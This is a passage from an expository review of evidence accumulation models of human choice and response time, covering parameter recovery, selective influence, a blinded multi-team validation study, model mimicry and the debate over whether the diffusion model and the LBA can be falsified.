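When errors are rare, drift rate and threshold trade off against each other. In the diffusion model with σ = 1, a person with a drift rate of 3 and a threshold of 1 has a mean decision time of 0.33 seconds and makes an error on 1 trial in 400. A person with a drift rate of 4 and a threshold of 1.33 has the same mean time and makes almost no errors. In 150 trials, neither is likely to make a mistake. The second person's times would be less spread out, but drift rates that vary across trials could make up most of the difference. The data therefore determine the ratio of drift rate to boundary separation much better than either value. With 150 trials and 1% errors, Lüken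 and colleagues recovered this ratio with a correlation of 0.94. The corresponding ratio for the LBA did not help with so few trials, as its correlation was 0.58.

Lüken and colleagues suspect that low error rates affect the LBA more because its predictions depend on the speed of each accumulator, while the diffusion model's depend only on the difference in evidence. They recommend tasks with 15% to 35% errors when there are about 150 trials, and at least 5% when there are many more. Asking people to be fast in some blocks and accurate in others improved parameter recovery in the diffusion model, but not in the LBA.

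Varying difficulty did not help either model, but error rates in the simulated difficulty conditions differed by only 2.5 to 5 percentage points, so when one condition had few errors, all of them did. Lüken and colleagues describe an earlier study by Ratcliff of eleven data sets in which difficulty ranged from very easy to nearly impossible. Drift rates in those data sets were well ordered even for the easiest stimuli, because the hard stimuli produced enough errors to determine the threshold, which was the same for all stimuli. The brightness experiment has this structure, with 33 levels sharing one threshold within each instruction, so it can provide usable drift rates for patches that K.R. hardly ever misjudged.

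Leak and inhibition are harder to separate. In the leaky competing accumulator with two options, inhibition pushes the two totals apart and leak pulls them together. As long as neither total reaches zero, leak and inhibition affect the difference between the totals only through leak minus inhibition. The difference therefore behaves the same with a leak of 3 and an inhibition of 2 as with a leak of 2 and an inhibition of 1. The sum of the totals depends on leak plus inhibition, so the data contain some information about each, but only through the sum's effect on when one total reaches its threshold. Steven Miletić and colleagues studied the recovery of this model's parameters in a 2017 paper. A researcher who wants to interpret an estimated leak should first run a recovery study with the planned design.

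### Deciding what may differ between conditions

If drift rate, boundary separation and non-decision time could all differ across the 66 conditions of the brightness experiment, the diffusion model would need 198 parameters for each student. Modellers reduce this number by deciding in advance which parameters each part of the experiment can affect. Typically, they let the stimulus affect drift rate and the instruction affect boundary separation.

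In EMC2, researchers write these decisions as formulas like those in ordinary regression. Strickland and colleagues recommend directly estimating the quantity a theory is about, such as the effect of accuracy instructions on the threshold. Thresholds must be positive, so the program usually works with their logarithms. Effects that add on the log scale multiply on the original scale, so an effect of 0.5 makes the threshold 1.65 times as high.

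The same approach can split the drift rates of a race model into two quantities. The difference between the rates for the correct and the wrong response measures how well the person distinguishes the options, and their sum measures how urgently the person processes both. Rates of 2.0 and 1.2 give a difference of 0.8 and a sum of 3.2. If a second task lowers the rates to 1.7 and 0.9, the difference is still 0.8, and the person is slower only because the sum has fallen to 2.6.

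Overly tight restrictions can shift an effect to the wrong parameter. Strickland and colleagues acknowledge that manipulations rarely affect exactly one parameter. In Heathcote and Love's word judgements, the conventional LBA reproduced only a fifth of the effect of instructions on errors until the variability of the drift rates could also change.

Posterior predictive checks can expose such failures. The modeller draws parameter sets from the fitted model, simulates a data set from each, and compares the simulated accuracy and response time quantiles with the real ones. A model can fit the average well and still miss the slow errors, so the comparison should cover each response and condition.

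Modellers choose between versions of a model by weighing the fit against the number of parameters. Under the Akaike information criterion (AIC), an extra parameter is justified if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 1. Under the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), the rise must exceed half the natural logarithm of the number of trials, which is about 3.5 for 1,200 trials. If three extra parameters raise the log-likelihood by 6 in total, the larger model is better by AIC and the smaller by BIC. The two criteria can therefore lead to different conclusions about which parameter an instruction changed. It is sensible to simulate data from both versions and see how often each criterion identifies the right one.

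### Designing the experiment

No fitting method can make up for a task that does not suit the model. Boag and colleagues advise researchers to plan the analysis before collecting data by deciding which parameters their hypothesis concerns, designing a task that meets the model's assumptions, and simulating the experiment to find out how many people and trials it needs.

The standard models assume that each trial contains one uninterrupted decision and ends in one response. The stimulus therefore needs a clear onset, and the equipment has to record precisely when the response begins. The stimulus should not change in strength or switch to favouring the other answer during a trial, because the models assume a constant average drift rate. They also assume a constant threshold, so researchers who suspect that it falls need one of the extended models.

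Fitting pools all trials of the same type, which assumes that the person's drift rate and threshold do not shift systematically across them. Someone who is still learning the task or getting bored breaks this assumption. Boag and colleagues note that more trials give more information but can make participants less engaged, and that researchers have to judge this balance for each task. The balance also depends on the question. Comparing two groups may need many people with modest numbers of trials, whereas measuring one person's drift rate and threshold, as a clinic might want to do, requires enough trials for that person to make a fair number of errors.

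## Do the fitted parameters measure what they are named for?

Older adults respond more slowly than younger adults in many laboratory tasks, and psychologists long explained this as a general slowing of thought. Ratcliff, Thapar and McKoon applied the diffusion model in 2001 and found that the two groups had similar drift rates in several tasks, and that the older adults were slower because they had higher thresholds and longer non-decision times. Evans and Wagenmakers (2020), in *Evidence Accumulation Models*, present this as evidence against the slowing theory. The argument assumes that drift rate measures the quality of the evidence and that the threshold measures caution. Parameter recovery cannot test this assumption, because it shows only that a program can return the values used to simulate the data.

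### One change, one parameter

Researchers test whether the parameters measure what they are named for by changing one feature of a task and checking which parameters change. Harder stimuli should lower only the drift rate, and an instruction to be careful should raise only the threshold. Making one answer correct more often should shift only the starting point, and an awkward way of responding should lengthen only the non-decision time. The assumption that each manipulation affects only its intended parameter is called selective influence. A parameter has convergent validity if the manipulation meant to change it does so, and discriminant validity if the other manipulations do not change it.

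In 2004, Andreas Voss, Klaus Rothermund and Jochen Voss asked 36 students whether squares contained more orange or more blue pixels. With σ = 1, a more even mix of colours cut the drift rate for mostly orange squares from 0.89 to 0.46. Accuracy instructions raised the boundary separation from 1.18 to 1.37, and having to press both keys with one finger raised the non-decision time from 0.47 to 0.73 seconds. Each manipulation changed the parameter it was meant to change, but accuracy instructions also added 50 ms to the non-decision time, and the one-finger rule changed the starting point and one of the drift rates.

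Arnold, Bröder and Bayen (2014), in *Empirical validation of the diffusion model for recognition memory*, ran similar tests on memory. In one experiment, 60 people studied 140 nouns and then had to tell them apart from 140 new ones. Half the participants saw a red warning screen for four seconds after every error, and the other half saw it after every response slower than a second. The careful group took 1,312 ms on average to respond, and the hurried group took 683 ms. With σ = 0.1, the boundary separation was 0.17 in the careful group and 0.09 in the hurried one, as expected. The careful group's non-decision time was also 130 ms longer, about a fifth of the difference in response time. The careful group's drift rate for new words was lower, at 0.09 against 0.17, although both groups drew their words from the same pool.

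These side effects may occur because the parameters are poor measures or because the instruction changes more than caution. For example, people who are in no hurry may press the key more slowly, and Arnold and colleagues accept this explanation for the effect on non-decision time.

In another of their experiments, participants tried to recognize pictures that they had seen twice, once or never, shown in random order. The drift rate towards "old" rose with repetition, as it should, but the estimated starting point also moved towards "old". That shift cannot be real, because participants could not know which kind of picture was coming. Arnold and colleagues point out that a higher drift rate and a starting point closer to "old" both speed up correct "old" responses, so a fitting program may divide one effect between the two. In all their experiments, though, the targeted parameter changed considerably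 more than the others.

### Seventeen teams and fourteen data sets

The researchers who fitted the models in these experiments knew what they had manipulated. In *The Quality of Response Time Data Inference*, Dutilh, Annis and colleagues (2018) kept this information from the people doing the fitting.

Twenty psychology students in Basel judged whether a cloud of 120 dots was drifting left or right, in 18 blocks of 156 trials. On easy trials 20% of the dots moved together, and on hard trials 10% did. Each block mixed the two so that the students could not adjust their caution to the difficulty. In speed blocks they saw "too slow" after any response over 0.8 seconds, and in accuracy blocks they saw "error" after a wrong answer. In about half the blocks, one direction was twice as common as the other, and the students knew which. On hard trials, accuracy instructions raised the proportion correct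 from 75% to 86% and the mean response time from 0.52 to 0.75 seconds.

From these trials Dutilh and colleagues built 14 data sets, each comparing a condition A with a condition B. Ease, caution and bias could each be higher in A, higher in B or the same in both, which makes 27 combinations, or 14 ignoring which condition is called A. For each data set, every team inferred whether ease, caution, bias and non-decision time differed, and in which direction, for a total of 56 inferences per team. The organizers had not tried to change non-decision time, so "no difference" was always the right answer for it. The teams knew that the task involved moving dots but not what differed between the conditions.

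Each of the 17 teams used a different procedure. Five used the simple diffusion model, five the full diffusion model and five the LBA. The other two fitted no model and relied on summary statistics and their experience of how such models behave.

On average, 71% of the inferences were right, with 74% for the simple diffusion model, 73% for the full one, 66% for the LBA and 74% for the teams without a model. A team that always answered "no difference" would have scored 52%, since that was the correct answer in 29 of 56 cases. The analyses were clearly informative, but experts using standard methods got more than a quarter of their inferences wrong on average.

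Raoul Grasman scored highest, 84%, with EZ2, an extension of the EZ method that can also estimate the starting point. He missed four real differences and reported five that the organizers had not created. The extra parameters of the full diffusion model gave no advantage. Dutilh and colleagues caution that every data set had only two conditions, and they expect complex models to do better in complex designs.

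### Caution mistaken for something else

Many of the errors followed a pattern. One data set compared hard trials under speed and accuracy instructions, so only caution should have differed. Teams using the diffusion model tended to report a longer non-decision time as well, and teams using the LBA often reported that the task had become easier. Caution differed in nine of the 14 data sets. A diffusion analysis whose only mistake was to report a false difference in non-decision time in all nine would score 84%.

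The diffusion model can explain slower responses by a higher threshold, a longer non-decision time or both. Dutilh and colleagues suggest that many methods find differences in non-decision time too readily because they rely on the fastest responses, which vary a lot between samples. Fits with EZ2, which uses the mean and variance of all response times, showed fewer such differences.

The LBA's mistakes probably have the same cause as its poor fit to Heathcote and Love's word judgements. A higher threshold removes only the errors that come from a head start, so any larger gain in accuracy also requires the drift rates to change.

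Most teams also detected no bias in three data sets where the biased condition came from accuracy blocks. In those blocks the students' choices had not shifted towards the more common direction, so the teams were probably right about the students' behaviour and were marked wrong because the manipulation had failed.

### When the right answer is in doubt

The 71% average assumes that accuracy instructions change only the threshold. Rae, Heathcote and colleagues (2014), in *The Hare and the Tortoise*, had already found evidence against this. In a brightness task, emphasizing speed lowered the quality of the evidence as well as the amount people required. Two accumulation models and a model-free test all gave this result, and the models also gave it for word judgements and recognition memory. People may try harder when asked to be accurate. Dutilh and colleagues also cite brain recordings by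 Gerhard Rinkenauer and colleagues, which suggest that instructions affect processes outside the decision.

Dutilh and colleagues therefore marked the answers again under each of these assumptions. The table gives the percentage of inferences that count as correct.

| Marking scheme | All teams | Simple diffusion | Full diffusion | LBA | No model | EZ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions change only the threshold | 71 | 74 | 73 | 66 | 74 | 84 |
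| They also change drift rate (11 data sets) | 78 | 78 | 77 | 76 | 84 | 80 |
| They also change non-decision time | 72 | 83 | 78 | 56 | 66 | 68 |
| Only the threshold, ignoring answers on non-decision time | 75 | 84 | 82 | 59 | 73 | 86 |

The second row leaves out three data sets in which the easier condition was also the less cautious one, which makes the right answer for ease unclear. For the remaining 11, Dutilh and colleagues give the new average as 85%, but the scores they list for the 17 teams average 78%. The average for the same 11 under the original marking was 75%, so the gain is small.

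A marking scheme favors a model when it counts that model's usual mistake as correct. The LBA scores 76% if instructions are assumed to change drift rate and 56% if they are assumed to change non-decision time. The ranking of models therefore depends on what the instructions actually change, which the experiment was not designed to test. Dutilh and colleagues suggest that instructions may affect both caution and drift rate, because every type of model did well under the scheme that assumes this. But a gain of about three points is weak support. Arnold and colleagues also found the opposite effect on drift rate, which was higher in the hurried group.

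The last row of the table is more encouraging for the diffusion model. Seven of its ten analyses scored above 80%, and one reached 93%. Dutilh and colleagues warn that they chose this comparison after seeing the results. They could make it only because they had not tried to change non-decision time.

### Does careful responding lengthen non-decision time?

In *Speed–accuracy manipulations and diffusion modeling*, Lerche and Voss ran simulations with parameter values typical of validation experiments to check whether biases in the fitting procedure create the longer non-decision times. The results suggested that the longer times were a real effect of the instruction rather than a product of trade-offs between parameters during fitting. However, the simulations do not show that the diffusion model itself describes the task correctly.

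In *Vision for the blind*, Smith and Lilburn argue that the standard model does not describe the moving-dots task correctly. The model assumes that evidence arrives at full strength as soon as accumulation begins. But in the hard displays of the blinded study, the coherent dots moved one pixel every six frames (100 ms), so the direction of motion could only emerge gradually.

Suppose the drift rate and the noise variance both start at zero and approach full strength with a time constant of 100 ms. Compared with evidence at full strength from the start, a decision that ends after 100 ms has lost the equivalent of 63 ms of evidence, and one that ends after 300 ms has lost 95 ms. In the standard model, this loss has to be included in non-decision time, which therefore seems about 30 ms longer for careful decisions. Smith and Lilburn reanalysed the blinded study's data with a model in which the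 evidence reaches full strength gradually. It fitted better overall and gave more meaningful parameter estimates. Their explanation suits moving dots, but it applies less clearly to the coloured squares and the nouns, where non-decision time also rose.

The effect can also fade with practice. In *Dissociable mechanisms of speed-accuracy tradeoff during visual perceptual learning*, instructions changed the non-decision times of six people in the first three training sessions but had no significant effect in the last three. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a small effect in the later sessions.

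Arnold and colleagues recommend holding a parameter constant across conditions when there are strong reasons to expect no change, since the model should fit poorly if that expectation is wrong. But *"Reliable organisms from unreliable components" revisited* reports that letting non-decision time vary with instructions substantially improves the fit of the standard diffusion model. If researchers hold non-decision time constant in such data, part of the effect of instructions may appear as a change in the threshold or the drift rate.

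### Do the diffusion model and the LBA agree?

In *Diffusion versus linear ballistic accumulation* (2011), Donkin, Brown, Heathcote and Wagenmakers asked whether conclusions depend on the choice of model. In simulations, the diffusion model and the LBA led to the same conclusions about changes in drift rate and non-decision time but different conclusions about changes in caution. When the researchers fitted both models to real data, the conclusions about caution matched closely. They concluded that the choice of model is unlikely to affect inferences from real data.

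The blinded study is less reassuring, because LBA and simple diffusion analyses gave the same answer to 62% of the questions on average. Two methods that were right 74% and 66% of the time would agree on a little over half if their mistakes were unrelated. Agreement was higher among teams using the same type of model. Two LBA teams gave the same answer to 55 of the 56 questions, and both had assumed that only one thing differed in each data set unless the evidence for more was extremely strong.

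The results conflict less than the two conclusions suggest. Much of the disagreement in the blinded study arose where caution differed, as did the conflict in the 2011 simulations. Donkin and colleagues also reanalysed data whose original interpretation they already knew, and Dutilh and colleagues note that this knowledge can influence an analyst's choices. An analyst who knows that only the instructions changed can choose sensible restrictions for either model, whereas the blinded teams had to consider every possible difference.

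### Ageing, clinical groups and ability

Comparisons between groups are harder to interpret because researchers cannot assign people an age or a diagnosis. If caution lengthens the estimated non-decision time, the longer non-decision times of older adults may partly reflect caution instead of slower perception or movement. Dutilh and colleagues make the same point about practice. In an earlier study, practice lowered both boundary separation and non-decision time, but it may have changed only caution.

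The finding that older and younger adults have similar drift rates is less vulnerable to this problem, but not immune. If trying to be accurate also raises drift rate, as Rae and colleagues found, older adults might match younger ones only because they try harder to be accurate. However, in a later study of ageing and recognition memory, Ratcliff, Thapar and McKoon let only the threshold vary between speed and accuracy instructions, and the model captured the effect of the instructions. A reanalysis with the LBA led to the same conclusion about ageing.

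*Autistic and non-autistic children's perceptual decision-making in visual orientation and motion tasks* reports that accuracy instructions increased children's boundary separation and non-decision time. If an effect and no effect were equally likely beforehand, the odds given the data were more than 100 to 1 in favour of each of these effects and about 14 to 1 against an effect on drift rate. The autistic children showed the same pattern when analysed separately. Drift rate therefore looks like the safer basis for comparing how well autistic and non-autistic children process the stimulus, since a difference in non-decision time could come from caution.

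Ratcliff and Rouder applied the model mainly to responses under about a second, which leaves open whether its parameters mean the same thing in slower decisions. Lerche and Voß (2019), in *Experimental validation of the diffusion model*, tested all four main parameters in a task that took several seconds per trial. Their results resembled those from fast tasks, which suggests that the parameters can keep their usual meaning in somewhat slower decisions.

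Claims about ability also need estimates that stay similar when the same person is tested again. Lerche and Voss (2016), in *Retest reliability of the parameters of the Ratcliff diffusion model*, tested 105 people on word judgements and recognition memory, and 128 on a priming task. The correlations between sessions were above 0.70 for drift rate and threshold separation in all three tasks. At a reliability of 0.70, a true correlation of 0.50 between drift rate and a perfectly measured ability would appear as about 0.42. However, stability does not show what a parameter measures, because a person's high drift rate in every session could reflect consistent effort rather than ability.

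## Can data tell the models apart?

Models with quite different mechanisms often predict nearly the same choices and response times, which psychologists call mimicry. A person's estimated drift rate can therefore be the same in every session even if the model is wrong.

For example, variable drift rates and leak can both explain why accuracy levels off in experiments where a signal tells people when to answer. The table compares two imaginary people, both with σ = 1. The first has a drift rate that varies across trials, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and no leak. The second has a drift rate of 0.9 on every trial, and the accumulated evidence leaks at a rate of 1.8 per second.

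| Signal to answer comes after | Correct, variable drift | Correct, leak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 s | 67% | 67% |
| 1 s | 76% | 79% |
| 3 s | 81% | 83% |
| A very long delay | 84% | 83% |

One person gets poor evidence on some trials and the other forgets good evidence, yet the two never differ by more than about 3 percentage points. Even with 1,000 answers at each delay, sampling error is more than 1 point on each figure, so an ordinary experiment could easily miss the difference.

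### Four models and three experiments

In 2004 Ratcliff and Smith fitted four models to accuracy and response time distributions from three experiments. The diffusion model and the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck model, which adds leak, each keep a single total of evidence. The other two were Vickers's accumulator model and a counter model in which units of evidence arrive at random moments. In all four, the rate of accumulation, the response criteria and the non-decision time could vary between trials.

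The diffusion model and the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck model with small or moderate leak were among the models that best accounted for the data. The accumulator model did as well only if its criteria followed an exponential distribution, in which a few trials have a very high criterion. Even then, it could not produce errors faster than correct responses. The counter model was not among the best.

Ratcliff and Smith also found a good deal of mimicry when they simulated data with one model and fitted another model to them. In the results that Bogacz and colleagues describe, the diffusion model and the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck model with little leak could each fit data simulated with the other, but the diffusion model could not fit data simulated with the race model.

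*Psychology and neurobiology of simple decisions*, a review by Smith and Ratcliff from the same year, describes a similar result for a task in which people judged whether the distance between dots was large or small. The diffusion model fitted these data with a drift rate that changed only with the distance and thresholds that changed only with the instructions to be fast or accurate, though it predicted too long a tail under accuracy instructions, among other misfits. The leaky competing accumulator fitted about as well, and other models did appreciably worse. A race between two independent, leaky diffusion processes had the right distribution shapes but could not produce fast errors until variable starting points and inhibition between the totals were added.

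These results are evidence against particular race models more than against race models in general. The linear ballistic accumulator (LBA), which Brown and Heathcote published four years later, and the racing diffusion model both produce fast errors with independent accumulators.

### How two totals become one

Simulations can show that two models behave alike, but they do not explain why. Bogacz and colleagues found the reason algebraically for simplified versions of six two-choice models. In the mutual inhibition model, their version of the leaky competing accumulator, the totals y₁ and y₂ receive inputs I₁ and I₂, leak at rate k and inhibit each other with strength w:

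dy₁ = (I₁ − ky₁ − wy₂) dt + σ dW₁,

dy₂ = (I₂ − ky₂ − wy₁) dt + σ dW₂.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the change in the difference D = y₁ − y₂, and adding them gives the change in the sum S = y₁ + y₂:

dD = [(I₁ − I₂) + (w − k)D] dt + √2·σ dW,

dS = [(I₁ + I₂) − (w + k)S] dt + √2·σ dW′.

If inhibition equals leak, the term with D disappears from the first equation, and the difference follows a plain diffusion with drift rate I₁ − I₂. The sum moves towards (I₁ + I₂)/(w + k) and stays near it when leak and inhibition are strong. The first total reaches its threshold Z when D + S = 2Z, so if S is nearly constant, the threshold for D is too.

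In one of Bogacz and colleagues' examples, the inputs are 4.41 and 3, σ is 0.33, Z is 0.4, and leak and inhibition are both 10. The sum of the two accumulators' activity settles at about 0.37 within a few twentieths of a second and then fluctuates by about 0.07. The difference between them therefore behaves like a diffusion with a drift rate of 1.41 and a threshold of about 0.43. When leak and inhibition are unequal, the difference follows the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process instead.

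| Model | Condition for becoming the diffusion model |
|---|---|
| Ornstein-Uhlenbeck | no leak |
| Mutual inhibition | leak and inhibition equal and strong |
| Feedforward inhibition, where each input also reduces the rival total | an input reduces the rival total as much as it raises its own |
| Pooled inhibition, where both totals excite a shared source of inhibition | the source reacts quickly, inhibition is strong, and each total's self-excitation cancels its leak |
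| Independent race | none |

The independent race is the exception. With no leak or inhibition, the difference between its accumulators still follows a plain diffusion, but their sum S keeps growing instead of settling, so the lead needed to win, 2Z − S, keeps shrinking. The race is therefore a diffusion whose threshold falls at a rate that varies from trial to trial.

The equivalence of the other models is only approximate. The equations let activation fall below zero, which the original leaky competing accumulator does not allow. The models also diverge when parameters vary between trials. If the two starting points vary independently and uniformly, their difference has a triangular distribution, not the uniform one used in the full diffusion model. If the two inputs vary independently, their sum changes from trial to trial, and so does the threshold for the difference. The versions with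 variability match exactly only if we also assume that the sum of the inputs and the sum of the starting points are the same on every trial.

### Models that can fit anything

Jones and Dzhafarov (2014) proved in *Unfalsifiability and Mutual Translatability of Major Modeling Schemes for Choice Reaction Time* that the diffusion model and the LBA can match any pattern of choices and response times if the variation between trials can take any form.

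The idea is easiest to see in the LBA, where a total that starts at zero reaches the threshold b at time t if its speed is b/t. Suppose a person answers correctly after 0.2 seconds on 50% of trials, correctly after 0.8 seconds on 40%, and wrongly after 0.8 seconds on 10%. With b = 1, let the correct accumulator have a speed of 5 on half the trials and 1.25 on the rest. Let the wrong accumulator have a speed just above 1.25 on a fifth of trials, chosen independently, and zero on the rest. The correct accumulator then wins at 0.2 seconds on half the trials. On the other half, the wrong accumulator wins just before 0.8 seconds one time in five, and the correct accumulator wins at 0.8 seconds otherwise. The model can match the data as closely as we like, but this distribution of speeds is implausible.

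The same recipe works for any smooth data. Let f_i(t) be the defective distribution of response i in the data, and S(t) the proportion of trials still undecided at time t. The accumulator for response i should then have finished by time t with probability

F_i(t) = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ f_i(u)/S(u) du).

Each finishing time T gives a speed b/T, and an independent race between these accumulators reproduces the original data. In the diffusion model, a decision that takes time t has a drift rate of θ/t if the response is correct and −θ/t if it is wrong. Noise within trials blurs the result, but multiplying the threshold and the drift rates by 100 makes the noise negligible without changing the travel times.

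Jones and Dzhafarov found that fixing which parameters an experimental manipulation may change does not restrict what the models can predict, with one exception. The models can fail if instructions to be fast or accurate are not allowed to change the drift rates. In the example, doubling the threshold would then double every decision time and leave errors at 10%, whereas people who take more care make fewer errors. Jones and Dzhafarov consider this restriction doubtful, and the finding by Rae and colleagues that instructions change the quality of evidence supports their doubt. Jones and Dzhafarov concluded that the predictions of both models come from assumptions about distributions, such as the normal distribution of drift rates, that modellers usually regard as technical details.

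Their paper also translates the diffusion model and the LBA into a framework that Grice introduced, in which accumulation is deterministic and the thresholds vary at random. The general framework can reproduce any data, although Brown and Heathcote count Grice's 1972 model among those that account poorly for errors. The translation shows that the diffusion model and the LBA make only a few simple predictions about data.

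### The replies

Philip Smith, Roger Ratcliff and Gail McKoon replied in the same year that Jones and Dzhafarov had refuted a model nobody uses. In the standard diffusion model, most of the variation in response times comes from noise within trials. Variation between trials mainly determines whether errors are faster or slower than correct responses. The models that can fit anything have little or no noise within trials, so on this view they are not really diffusion models.

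In *The falsifiability of actual decision-making models* (2014), Andrew Heathcote, Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and Scott Brown agree that a model with arbitrarily flexible distributions could fit any data, and say this is why nobody had proposed one in over half a century. They reject the conclusion that existing models succeed because of their assumptions about distributions.

Jones and Dzhafarov replied that it is worth knowing which assumptions produce a model's predictions, even if researchers test only the model as a whole. They argued that nobody had defended the normal distribution as a claim about psychology, and that requiring a minimum amount of noise within trials would be a new assumption made to save the model. They also simulated a diffusion model with as much noise within trials as in published fits. Its drift rates had a single-peaked distribution that instructions could not change.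 Even with these constraints, models with different theoretical assumptions could mimic each other.

The criticism applies more strongly to the LBA. It has no noise within trials, so the shape of its response time distributions depends directly on the distribution of speeds. If b = 1 and no speed were below 1, for example, no decision could take longer than a second. The long tail comes from the slow speeds that a normal distribution allows. In the diffusion model, noise alone produces the tail, so its shape depends less on the assumed distributions. Ratcliff tested this in 2013 by simulating data with other between-trial distributions and fitting the standard model to them. The fits recovered the parameters well except when their values were extreme or non-decision times had a skewed distribution.

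Restricting which parameters may change between conditions also makes a model easier to test. Bogacz and colleagues fitted the diffusion model to people judging moving dots with different pauses between trials. Only the threshold could change with the pause, and for one participant, whose σ was 0.33, it rose from 0.16 to 0.26. With drift rate and variability held constant, the model reproduced this person's switch from fast errors to slow ones. A fit like this supports the model together with its normal and uniform distributions, but cannot test the model separately from those distributions.

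### Strengthening one option at a time

Models can mimic each other more easily when the stimulus makes the options compete. In the brightness experiment, every pixel that changes from black to white supports "bright" and weakens "dark", so two accumulators that never interact still behave as if they did. Teodorescu and Usher (2013), in *Disentangling Decision Models*, argue that such stimuli cannot separate independent models from competitive ones. Brown and Heathcote built the same competition into the LBA, whose accumulators are otherwise independent, by making its mean drift rates add up to 1.

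Teodorescu and Usher recommend stimuli that let the experimenter change the strength of each option separately. For example, when people judge which of two lines is more horizontal, the experimenter can tilt one line and leave the other alone. If the correct option stays the same and its rival gets stronger, an independent race model predicts that the time until the first accumulator finishes can only get shorter, while the diffusion model predicts a lower drift rate and so a longer decision.

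The next table illustrates this with two invented cases. In the race model, each response needs three units of evidence. Units arrive at random, at an average rate of six per second for the correct response, while the average rate for the incorrect response rises from three to five per second. In the diffusion model, with σ = θ = 1, the drift rate falls from 1 to 0.5.

| Model | Errors, weak rival | Errors, strong rival | Mean time, weak rival | Mean time, strong rival |
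|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent race | 21% | 42% | 0.44 s | 0.37 s |
| Diffusion model | 12% | 27% | 0.76 s | 0.92 s |

Both models predict more errors, but they predict opposite changes in response time. This test works only if people use the same thresholds in both conditions, since a race model would also predict slower responses if people raised their thresholds for hard trials. Teodorescu and Usher constrained the parameters for this reason.

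Three studies compared five models. One was an independent race. In two others, the inputs competed, either because they were scaled to a fixed total or because each input counted against the other accumulator. Competition came later in the last two, which were the leaky competing accumulator and a model that accumulated the difference between the strongest option and the next strongest. The models with late competition predicted slower responses on harder trials, while the independent race predicted faster ones. For the models with competition between inputs, predictions varied by model and condition. Overall, the experiments supported late competition.

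A related test is to strengthen both options equally, leaving the difference between them unchanged. The diffusion model predicts no change if only the drift rate depends on the stimulus. The mutual inhibition model predicts faster responses, because larger inputs raise the sum and lower the threshold for the difference. In Bogacz and colleagues' example, adding 1 to both inputs lowers that threshold from 0.43 to 0.33 and the mean decision time from about 0.30 to 0.23 seconds.

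Teodorescu, Rani Moran and Usher ran such an experiment in 2016, asking people which of two patches was brighter. People responded faster when both patches were brighter, even when the difference or the ratio between them stayed the same. This contradicts the diffusion model in its usual form, but the researchers found two explanations for it: inhibition between accumulators, and a diffusion of differences whose noise grows with stimulus intensity.

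In 2018 Ratcliff, Chelsea Voskuilen and Teodorescu confirmed that the standard diffusion model could not fit data of this kind if only the drift rate changed. It could fit them if either the noise within trials or the variability of drift rates between trials also changed with overall brightness, but the test did not distinguish between these two explanations. The leaky competing accumulator did not fit the data as well.

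### Changing the evidence during a trial

Experimenters can also vary the evidence during a decision. In 2008 Roozbeh Kiani and colleagues added brief pulses of motion to a display of moving dots and found that early pulses affected choices more than late ones. They explained this with a diffusion between two thresholds, in which evidence that arrives after the total reaches a threshold has no effect. Leak should make late pulses matter more, because older evidence fades.

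*Using time-varying evidence to test models of decision dynamics* (Tsetsos, Gao, McClelland and Usher, 2012) showed that the leaky competing accumulator can also favour early evidence. When inhibition is stronger than leak, the difference D amplifies itself, so early evidence has more influence than later evidence. An advantage for early evidence therefore cannot distinguish the two models.

Their experiments repeated the finding when people had to be ready to respond quickly at the end of the display. With less time pressure, the advantage of early pulses was much weaker. For two of the ten participants, early pulses counted more in short displays, but this advantage shrank or reversed in longer ones. The leaky competing accumulator can reproduce this shift in weight from early to late evidence, but the diffusion model with thresholds cannot, whatever its parameters. This evidence against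 the diffusion model comes from two people.

### Showing the same stimulus twice

Repeating a stimulus exactly can show where variation between trials comes from. Suppose people get 80% of patches right. If all the variation came from noise within trials, two answers to an identical patch would agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). If instead half the patches were easier (95% correct) and half harder (65% correct), the average would still be 80%, but the two answers would agree about 73% of the time, because people would tend to get the same patches wrong both times.

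In 2018 Ratcliff, Voskuilen and McKoon reported five perceptual experiments of this kind. In all five, the two answers agreed more often than they would if the only noise were within trials. The researchers took this as evidence, without relying on any model fit, that drift rates vary from trial to trial, and they used the agreement to estimate how much of that variation came from the stimulus.

Nathan Evans, Gabriel Tillman and Wagenmakers replied that the result does not require random variation in drift rates, because lasting differences between patches would also produce it. They suggest replacing random variability in the models with explanations of what varies. The experiments still count against a model that gives all patches of the same nominal difficulty an identical drift rate. But they do not show how much noise there is within trials. Different answers to an identical patch could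 come from a fluctuation during the decision, which the LBA does not allow, or from a lapse of attention that lasted the whole trial, which it does.

### Noise with sudden jumps

Most models with noise during the decision assume that the noise is normally distributed. In a Lévy flight, the steps come from a distribution with heavier tails, so the total occasionally makes a large jump. A parameter α sets how heavy the tails are, with normal noise at α = 2 and Cauchy noise at α = 1. A step of more than five scale units occurs about once in eight draws from the Cauchy distribution, while a normal variable is more than five standard deviations from its mean about once in 1.7 million draws.

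A jump can carry the total over the wrong threshold soon after accumulation begins, which offers another explanation for the fast errors that Laming and Ratcliff attributed to variable starting points. In *Sequential sampling models with variable boundaries and non-normal noise*, Andreas Voss, Veronika Lerche and colleagues (2019) compared six models on a task in which people classified characters as letters or numbers. Participants saw either one character or several, and were told to be either fast or accurate. Lévy flights fitted better than the standard diffusion, and there was little evidence for thresholds that fall during the decision. Heavier-tailed noise may also account for stray responses unrelated to the decision, so the better fit does not show that evidence arrives in jumps.

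Some newer models are built differently but behave much like the diffusion model. *"Reliable organisms from unreliable components" revisited* describes work by Smith and McKenzie on evidence that circulates in loops of neurons. Activity in each loop decays, but new activity keeps joining it, so the average input and the noise both grow steadily over time. This growth offsets the decay, and the total behaves much like an ordinary diffusion. With two such totals, the model predicted choices and response times about as well as established models. Since the model was meant to explain how neurons could produce a diffusion, its similarity to the diffusion model counts as a success.

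## What do response times reveal about preferences?

People take longest to choose between options they like about equally. Psychologists observed this in judgements of favourite colours in the 1930s. Konovalov and Krajbich (2019), in *Revealed strength of preference*, found it in choices about risk, delayed payments and sharing money with a stranger. From each person's choices, they estimated how much that person disliked losing, waiting or inequality, and then calculated how far each question lay from the person's indifference point, where both options are equally attractive. For example, if a person values $40 in 30 days at 40/(1 + 30k) dollars today, they are indifferent between it and $25 today when k is 0.02, and prefer to wait when k is lower. In every data set, the mean response time peaked at the indifference point, whether people had three seconds to answer, ten seconds or no limit.

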